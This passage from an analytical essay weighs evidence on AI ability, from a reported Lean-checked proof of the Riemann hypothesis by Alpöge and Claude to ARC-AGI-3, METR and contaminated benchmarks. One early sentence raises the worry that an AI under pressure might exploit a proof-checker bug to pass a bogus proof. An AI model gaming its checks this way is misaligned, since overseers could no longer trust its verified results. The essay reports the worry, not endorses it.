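1. Is the formal statement the right one? Alpöge used the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted. It comes from the work that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe. A subtle slip in a new definition could have made the theorem trivial.
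2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same file of elementary proof steps.
3. Does it prove that statement? Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted it. They read the exported steps without running any of Alpöge's code, so malicious code in the library could not have interfered.

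The last question mattered because Lean had recently had serious bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bogus proof could pass as checked in every stable version up to 4.33.1. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists that version. Some people also worried that an AI system under pressure to deliver a proof might exploit such a bug instead. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner says he has never seen an AI agent try this unless asked to.

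Breitner had just finished supervising work on con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof of its consistency. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, so Claude produced one of the programs that certified its own theorem. This is less worrying because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and other people's checkers, including nanoda, which took 28 minutes, also accepted the Riemann proof. A false proof would have needed to get past all of them. Andrew Sutherland, who ran the checks at MIT, put the chance of a problem at about zero, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*.

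### Who did what

By Alpöge's account, he chose the approach and Claude did much of the hardest technical work. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution, several times over. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated $m$ times at each of $N$ solutions, then

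$$mN \le D, \quad\text{so}\quad N \le \frac{D}{m}.$$

More repeats can therefore give a tighter bound. Repeats can be found with calculus, because a repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. The obstacle was that whole numbers have no derivative in this sense.

Alpöge says he worked out how to combine two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real one. They replaced repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each link standing in for one more repeat. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces the passage that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians: for a sum over prime powers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$, which is a thousand links when $X$ is a million. Alpöge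 wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

Proof checkers cannot confirm this division of labour. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that he doesn't know how much of Alpöge's record of new theorems reflects Alpöge's skill and how much reflects access to better models and more computing power. Outsiders could not repeat the work to find out, because Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released.

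The timing also invited suspicion. The announcement came the day after Anthropic's record stock market debut, Gulf News reports. According to Mint (2026), Alpöge made the discovery late on 15 November and then messaged the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading was false. Outsiders checked the proof, so the timing has no bearing on whether it is correct. The timing is a reason for caution about his description of Claude's role, because Anthropic benefits if Claude looks brilliant. But mathematicians also have reasons to stress their own part in a discovery, and Alpöge played his down.

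An attempt with much less guidance achieved less. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, had produced a new partial result on the proportion of zeros with real part 1/2. According to Scientific American, 650 ideas failed, 60 subordinate copies of Claude vetted the work, and staff offered little beyond encouragement. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said at the time that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the full hypothesis. Alpöge chose a different approach for the November proof, which suggests that his guidance mattered, though the two attempts may have differed in other ways.

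### A proof that people don't yet understand

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but doesn't fully prove any of them. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and the shorter version passed the same kinds of checks. How quickly they did this suggests that much of the original length was padding, but 76,000 lines of Lean are still very hard to read.

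The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers \$1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a two-year wait. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 4 December the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance. The institute said that its principles still concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding, and that it sees value in an unhurried evaluation.

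Mathematicians disagree about what Alpöge has achieved. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari disagrees, because he thinks finding a proof and understanding it are now separate achievements. He thinks Alpöge almost literally "discovered" the proof, as one might find a book in a library, and that work on the hypothesis can now begin. He later agreed with a reader that the comparison gives Alpöge too little credit. Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Eugenia Cheng compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a feat of engineering but not of mountaineering.

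De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a real proof must give people understanding. Even if they are right, that doesn't change what the system did. If the code contains a valid derivation of the hypothesis from the axioms, someone or something found a derivation that nobody had published. Their argument does matter to how valuable the discovery is, since mathematicians wanted a proof largely for the ideas it would bring, and nobody can yet say how good the ideas in this one are.

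Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find such a proof. A rival draft by Alessandro Masullo, a former student of Conrad's, might count against that. Masullo wrote its roughly 900 pages without AI over almost twelve years and released them on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. Conrad finds the draft credible and without major gaps, but Masullo says it is not fit for submission. Calegari doubts that it will succeed, partly because he had heard of earlier sweeping claims by Masullo.

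### Fluids and 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Another of the Clay Institute's prize problems is, roughly, whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a version in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted proofs that solutions of related fluid equations can break down under such a force. Buckmaster credited the basic idea of their programme to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had studied forced breakdowns for several years. The discovery therefore drew on research that people had already begun.

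A dispute over credit followed. Buckmaster alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Mathematicians told AFP in November that OpenAI's proof appeared correct but still needed full vetting. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge and Buckmaster then claimed in a 79-page paper that a fluid can break down without any outside force. This would be a stronger result, but their proof depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

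In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Buzzard says that about 45 per cent came with Lean code and that OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error. These retractions don't establish an error rate, because people will need years to read the rest carefully. As of mid-November nobody had systematically checked the Lean code against Buzzard's four questions. McBurnett checked that all the formal proofs were internally consistent, but a consistent proof may still prove something other than what the manuscript claims. The number of manuscripts also doesn't show how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

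### Erdős problems and how often machines fail

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which allow a better estimate. Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of them. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Tony Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a system based on Google's Gemini model on 700 problems that the database listed as open. Another program filtered the answers, and experts graded 200 of those that remained. They found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant. Eight of those 13 problems had already been solved in the literature, leaving five solutions that seemed new.

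The success rate for new solutions was 5 in 700, or 0.7 per cent, and the experts graded forty answers for each new solution. Feng and colleagues think the problems they resolved had stayed open more because few people had looked at them than because they were hard. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing it. These results come from early 2026, and later models have done better on individual problems. In May, for example, an AI system disproved a conjecture of Erdős's that had been open for 80 years, though one success doesn't show how a system would do on the whole list.

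People overlook earlier work too. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon found a counterexample to a conjecture for which Erdős had offered \$1,000, then discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different one in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, notes that they used ChatGPT to write a machine-checked proof. The people found the result and the machine formalised it, so a headline such as "AI solves Erdős problem" would have been wrong about both the machine's role and the novelty of the answer.

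### A contested enzyme

Outside mathematics, a machine's contribution is harder to separate from what people already knew. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the same system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If so, crediting Claude with an original idea would require comparing its output with what the group had told it. Lean can check a proof, but no comparable tool can check who had an idea first, and only laboratory work can show what an enzyme does.

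### Do machines only recombine?

The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the claim that machines only recombine existing material, if that claim means that their output contains nothing essentially new. The training data can't have contained a proof that nobody had written. (Masullo had shared his draft privately, but he did not use AI, and his approach is completely different.) The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote earlier in 2026 was a different kind of achievement, because mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true and why. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in eleven days. Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise the same theorem, said we learned nothing about mathematics from the result.

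The claim may instead mean that machines build new results only from known parts. The Riemann proof does use many published theorems and adapts a method from 1969, but human mathematicians also work this way. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, said that people prize problems like this one because solving them should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between seemingly unrelated areas. A new connection is a combination, the first of Boden's three kinds of creativity. If recombining known ideas can settle the Riemann hypothesis, then working only by recombination hardly limits what a machine can discover.

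A stronger objection is that these successes are unrepresentative. Companies announce what works, and they can choose famous problems that suit their systems. thezvi answers that this doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it for decades as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. This is a good reply to the suspicion that someone chose the target after the fact, but other forms of selection remain. Proofs are unusually easy to check, which suits systems that generate many attempts and keep what passes. A system that wrote history or planned a hospital would have no comparable checker to catch its mistakes. An expert with rare knowledge of the field also chose the approach. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

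None of the cases is yet a clear example of Boden's third kind of creativity, in which someone changes the rules of a space of ideas. The Riemann proof rests on Lean's three standard axioms and answers a question that Riemann asked. The chain of theta lifts might still prove transformative if it gives mathematicians a general way to do with whole numbers what calculus does with polynomials. Mathematicians can judge that once they understand it and have tried it on other problems, and they would then also have to work out how much of the idea was Alpöge's. People chose the question in nearly every case. The August result is a partial exception because it was a by-product of Claude's failed attempt to prove the hypothesis itself, but it extended research that mathematicians had begun.

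## Tests of general ability and performance outside tests

A system that helps to prove a famous theorem may still be bad at most of the cognitive work people do, so finding out whether machines are human-level requires comparing them with people on many kinds of task. Some researchers think the results are already clear. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Musser mentions a 2023 essay in which Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar claim, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

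### The claim that the question is settled

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, they look for breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each). They don't require perfection or mastery of every task, which no person has, and they don't require a machine to work as a brain does.

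Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers. A system reaches the lowest tier if it can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. It reaches the expert tier if it performs at gold-medal level in olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. The highest tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any humans make. They thought that the best models of February 2026 had reached the first two tiers. They concluded that we should credit these models with general intelligence, since we credit other people with it on much weaker evidence.

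Much of the comment answers objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes with their replies. One objection is that models confidently state falsehoods. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and cognitive biases. This is true, but people are often better at knowing when they might be wrong, and a professor can usually say which parts of an answer are uncertain. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent on a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. That is roughly how often it gave a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, when it didn't know the right one. The earlier figure was 92 per cent, so models are improving, but slowly enough that the problem still matters to anyone who relies on them.

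Another objection is that models need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Their argument works for chess, where the master only has to play. But most jobs require people to keep learning, so a machine that learned slowly would eventually do the work worse than a person would.

Critics also say that today's models rarely start anything unless a user asks. Chen and colleagues compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, replied that general intelligence may require the ability to form new goals when circumstances change. The comparison is also incomplete for anyone who measures intelligence by work, because many jobs include noticing what needs to be done.

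Chen and colleagues make a good case that language models have broad competence comparable in many respects to an individual person's. But *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that their comment switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term many people use for a machine that could do nearly any job. The evidence in the comment doesn't establish that language models could do that.

### Does it matter how a machine gets its answers?

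*Nature* later published replies to Chen and colleagues. In one, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that they treat both people and language models as black boxes. He argues that we have no explanation of human behaviour that leaves out intelligence, whereas we know that language models work by statistically optimising their predictions of text. He doesn't think AGI is impossible in principle, but he would accept that a machine had it only if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour.

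No machine could meet this condition, because whatever a machine does comes from its mechanism. Neuroscientists may one day explain everything people do in terms of neurons, but nobody would then conclude that people are not intelligent. The known mechanism also may not explain much. Knowing that a network learned to predict text doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem, and Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the comment, says we don't understand why these systems succeed.

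The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a stronger version of the objection on Daily Nous. He imagines an enormous look-up table that lists a suitable reply to everything anyone might type. It would do well in any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table is physically impossible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400}$ possible strings of a hundred words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this but says it doesn't affect his point, which is about what "intelligence" means.

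Maudlin compares judging intelligence to judging fruit in a grocery store. A glance is normally enough to recognise the fruit, but not if you know people have worked hard to make convincing imitations. How a system produces its answers is therefore evidence about how it will do on other tasks. If a model has memorised the answers to a test, its score is weak evidence of how it will do on anything else.

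Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus similarly argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that very different processes can produce the same output. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident verdicts. Anyone who looked only at the ratings would have missed this weakness. But the researchers found it by observing behaviour, so it is a reason to use better behavioural tests rather than to think that behaviour can't settle the matter.

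Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that success on familiar tests isn't evidence of such competence. The natural response is to test systems on tasks they have never seen.

### Learning unfamiliar games

François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, helped create a series of tests based on this idea. In the third, ARC-AGI-3, the player gets a two-dimensional, turn-based game with no instructions and must work out the controls, the rules and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans, so trying everything at random scores poorly. When the test launched in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs it, reported that humans scored 100 per cent and the best AI 0.26 per cent. According to Semafor, Chollet said that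 any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

The human figure of 100 per cent means that people could solve every game, not that each person solved them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize published two very different results for it. Both come from games that ARC Prize keeps off the public site. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a full list, from which these are some of the scores:

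| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference comes from what Astra could remember. Models like Astra write out private reasoning before they act. The standard software discards this reasoning after each move and passes on only the notes that the model chose to keep. Astra therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, like a player with amnesia who keeps a diary. The other software preserves the reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it becomes too long. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with these features even when it did no private reasoning, so memory made much more difference than extra thinking. (In the standard set-up it did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because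 it then wrote more of its thinking in the notes.)

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its standard set-up treats every developer's models alike. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with notes alone.

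The standard set-up is better for comparing one model with another. TNW explains that the widely reported comparison of 99.9 per cent for Astra with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol was misleading, because only Astra had the memory features. The fair comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8, which is still an enormous improvement. But the second set-up seems fairer for comparing a machine with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and the extra software gives Astra no information about the games. ARC Prize also tried letting Astra write its own programs to solve the games, but those results aren't comparable with the human scores because the human players had no such tools.

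Astra also learned new games from less experience than people did. With the memory features, it used fewer actions than the median successful player from the public on 96 per cent of levels. This partly answers the complaint that models learn inefficiently, although Astra needed an enormous amount of training beforehand.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, unlike most jobs and conversations. Developers can also prepare their models using the 25 public games and similar ones. Even so, anyone who said in early 2026 that language models couldn't handle unfamiliar situations has to explain why they can now handle these games.

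By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores should not be compared with Astra's 62.7, because memory features can change a score so much. Most other models on the list scored far lower. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles don't involve exploration, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. A model can therefore do very well on one test of reasoning and fail almost completely on another that people find easy.

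### A profile of ten abilities

ARC-AGI-3 tests one important ability, so even a perfect score says little about general competence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a wider view in *A Definition of AGI*, where they count a system as AGI if it matches a well-educated adult. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' standard classification of human mental abilities. They test ten abilities and give each one up to 10 points, so a system that matches the adult on all of them scores 100. They scored two OpenAI models:

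| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for reading, writing and mathematics but none for storing long-term memories. A model's weights are fixed after training, so what it learns in one conversation is normally gone in the next. Engineers can give it notes or a record of earlier conversations, but Hendrycks and colleagues think that such workarounds can hide a missing ability. Astra's memory features are one such workaround. They were enough for games that end after a few levels, but this doesn't show whether they would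 be enough for a colleague who has to learn a company's habits over several years.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the total can mislead, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be like a brilliant person with amnesia. The equal weights are also a choice, like the weighting in Majumdar's example of arithmetic and conversation. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and later models would probably score higher on several rows, especially reasoning about new problems. The profile is still useful because, unlike a single score, it shows where a machine is weak.

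### How long a task can a machine finish?

METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by how long the same work takes people. Its researchers time skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then record how often a model completes each one. Success becomes less likely as the tasks get longer, and the model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half of the time. A simple curve of this kind is

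$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the horizon and $k$ measures how quickly success falls off. If $k$ were 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 3 hours. METR put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because its set of tasks can't give reliable values beyond that. So METR's figures no longer show how far the newest models have got. The horizon also applies to well-defined tasks that someone can score, and 16 hours of these may be very different from two days at work.

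### What high scores can hide

Systems might score well on a test because they have seen the answers. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which often include published test questions. Landgrebe and Smith describe an experiment by Deng and colleagues, who hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Some commercial models could supply the missing option, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. According to a review of 55 studies, no method of detecting whether a model has already seen test material is consistently reliable.

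The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. AI developers often used scores on it to advertise new models. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found that 59.4 per cent of them had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct programs. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

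Models that remember solutions score higher than they should, and models whose correct programs fail a faulty test score lower. The flawed problems alone made up at least 16 per cent of the whole set. The audit mainly shows that the scores were unreliable. It doesn't establish whether they were too high or too low overall, though Landgrebe and Smith treat it as evidence against machine ability.

A system can also do well on a test without using the ability the test is supposed to measure. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite work by Gu and colleagues in which models answering medical questions stayed accurate when key information was removed but became unreliable when the questions were changed slightly. A system that can answer a question about a scan without the scan is probably relying on clues in the wording.

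Companies can inflate scores by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model there and released only the one that did best. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions, and chance makes their ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 19 points above the versions' true level. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. TNW also reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it, mostly in its own favour.

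Newer tests deal well with some of these problems. ARC Prize uses only non-public tasks for its main results (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so models are much less likely to have memorised them. SWE-bench Pro also includes code that isn't publicly available. When it came out, leading models scored about 23 per cent, compared with more than 70 per cent for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith admit that harder tasks explain part of the gap. Models are even less likely to have memorised answers to open problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026.

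Keeping test questions hidden can't prevent developers from training on similar ones, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a result can depend on the software around the model. The case against test scores is strong for older public tests and much weaker for the best recent ones. But even the recent tests don't show whether success on a short task with a clear goal carries over to ordinary work.

### Paid work and research

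*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" between models' answers and their actions when they act on their own. A model might give instructions for checking a budget but then fail to check its own. One way to look for such gaps is to give AI systems work that people have paid for.

The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested AI systems on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production and game design. The projects had taken professionals about 29 hours on average. Evaluators compared each system's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. AI systems were already winning olympiad medals, so the result shows how poorly examination scores predicted performance on paid work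 in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about the systems of late 2026, which are far better at long tasks and at using computers.

In a small study from July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. Another attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and people may be too critical of work on a question they have answered themselves. But the results are consistent with the experiments on research ideas, in which the machine's proposals looked better before anyone tried them.

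Quattrociocchi and colleagues also find the economic evidence hard to reconcile with general intelligence. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms get meaningful returns from it. But Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, and the studies they cite on how many work tasks AI could do date from 2023, before most of the improvements described above. Firms can also be slow to change how they work even when a machine is capable, as they were with electric motors, so low returns are weak evidence about what the machines could do.

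Programming offers more direct evidence because companies already use a great deal of machine-written code. Landgrebe and Smith blame such code for high maintenance costs and for system failures, including outages at Amazon in March 2026. They also say that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. On this account, the models are useful assistants but can't yet do the whole job unsupervised, since the job includes deciding whether the code suits the rest of the system.

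### Driving and household skills

Shortly after the Riemann announcement in November 2026, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied on 22 November that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV (2026) reports him saying that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of training data still have not achieved fully autonomous driving. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

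LeCun was referring to level 5 on the standard scale of driving automation, at which a car can drive itself anywhere a person could. Nobody has achieved that, but Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver in several American cities. This is level 4, because the cars keep to certain areas and conditions. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places, and found 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Most of these researchers work for Waymo, and serious crashes are rare enough that the exact figure is uncertain. Still, the evidence suggests that machines can drive more safely than people in the areas where they operate. They remain less flexible, since a person who has learned to drive in Phoenix can also drive on a farm track.

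One user replied to LeCun that the 17-year-old had really had 17 years of training rather than 20 hours. That is a fair point, because teenagers already understand how objects and people move. But 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, and if companies have even one billion hours of driving data, they have ten thousand times as much. LeCun is therefore right that people learn to drive far more efficiently, and Astra's success at simple games doesn't contradict this.

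The evidence on robots supports LeCun more clearly. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not trained in, which earlier robots could rarely do. The company's robots were slow and made mistakes that a child would not make. Little of what household skills involve is written down, so robots have much less to learn from than language models do.

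LeCun's examples are a good answer to Musk, since one proof can't show that a machine exceeds people in virtually all domains. But the examples count against human-level intelligence only if it includes physical skill. Many definitions exclude physical skill, and Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. Their example is Stephen Hawking, who did physics while almost completely paralysed. The philosopher Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues had defined general intelligence by what humans can do. Hawking had also grown up with a healthy body, so his case doesn't show that someone could learn to think like him without one.

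The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that cognitive and physical intelligence can be separated. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among the fallacies that make people too optimistic about AI. If human reasoning depends on the body and emotions, leaving out physical tasks doesn't leave a self-contained set of cognitive ones, and a system without a body should have gaps in its thinking too.

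This may be true of people without being true of machines, because abilities can evidently be connected differently in the two. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics or play chess, whereas Agüera y Arcas sees no clear separation between language and reasoning in language models. Language models have no bodies and have already done many things that people once thought required broad human experience, so a good deal of cognitive work must be possible for them without that experience. How much is not possible without it is an empirical question, and jobs that depend on judging a physical situation, such as planning repairs to an old house, would be a good test.

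### How uneven can a general intelligence be?

Mitchell has also argued, with David and John Krakauer, that intelligence means doing "more with less", by finding compact ideas that apply in many situations. On this view, adding more specialised skills to a machine would not make it intelligent. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) replies that this standard would also exclude most intelligent human action. It argues that human expertise is brittle and confined to particular fields too, so a machine made of millions of specialised modules, an "archipelago of experts", should count as generally intelligent.

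The reply is right that people's abilities are uneven. A grandmaster may be hopeless at cooking, and a surgeon may be unable to write a program. But nearly every adult, whatever their speciality, can remember last week's conversation, tidy an unfamiliar room and say "I don't know" when they don't. Current machines are most clearly weak at these ordinary abilities. Almost every job requires remembering what happened last week, whereas an employer can hire a surgeon who can't program.

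## The step from human-level machines to superintelligence

A machine that overcame these weaknesses and matched people at everything would still not be a superintelligence. Good argued that superintelligence would follow, because a machine that was better than people at designing machines would start a series of ever better designs. He thought there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

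At most, this shows that the machine could design a better one, not how much better it would be or how long the work would take. Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent more intelligent than the original machine, the next one adds 5 percentage points, the one after that 2.5, and so on. Each machine would be more intelligent than the last, but the total gain would never exceed 20 per cent.

Good's idea requires each round of improvements to make the next round more productive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it as a feedback process that can involve people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, so the idea doesn't depend on a program that rewrites its own code.

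### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers divides the path to superintelligence into three premises, each on the condition that nothing intervenes:

1. Equivalence: there will be human-level AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is human-level AI, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Amplification: if there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence. By this he means AI at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

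The extension premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust it to have children far more intelligent than anyone alive. If the method behind human-level AI were equally hard to improve, progress might stop at the human level.

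Copying a brain might produce human-level intelligence by a method that can't be extended to produce greater intelligence. Engineers might run a scanned brain without knowing which changes would make it more intelligent. They could still run it faster, copy it, and test changes on the copies. Chalmers adds that emulated researchers might find an extendible method sooner than we would, but someone would still have to find it.

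Trained systems meet the condition more clearly. Developers have improved them many times by using larger networks, more data and longer training, and nothing in the procedure refers to the human level. The training data may be a limit, since a network that only imitates people has no examples of anything better. Go programs far surpassed the best human players by training on games against themselves, where the rules determine who won. Most subjects have no such rules, so beyond the human level developers need another fast and reliable way to tell better work from worse, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem.

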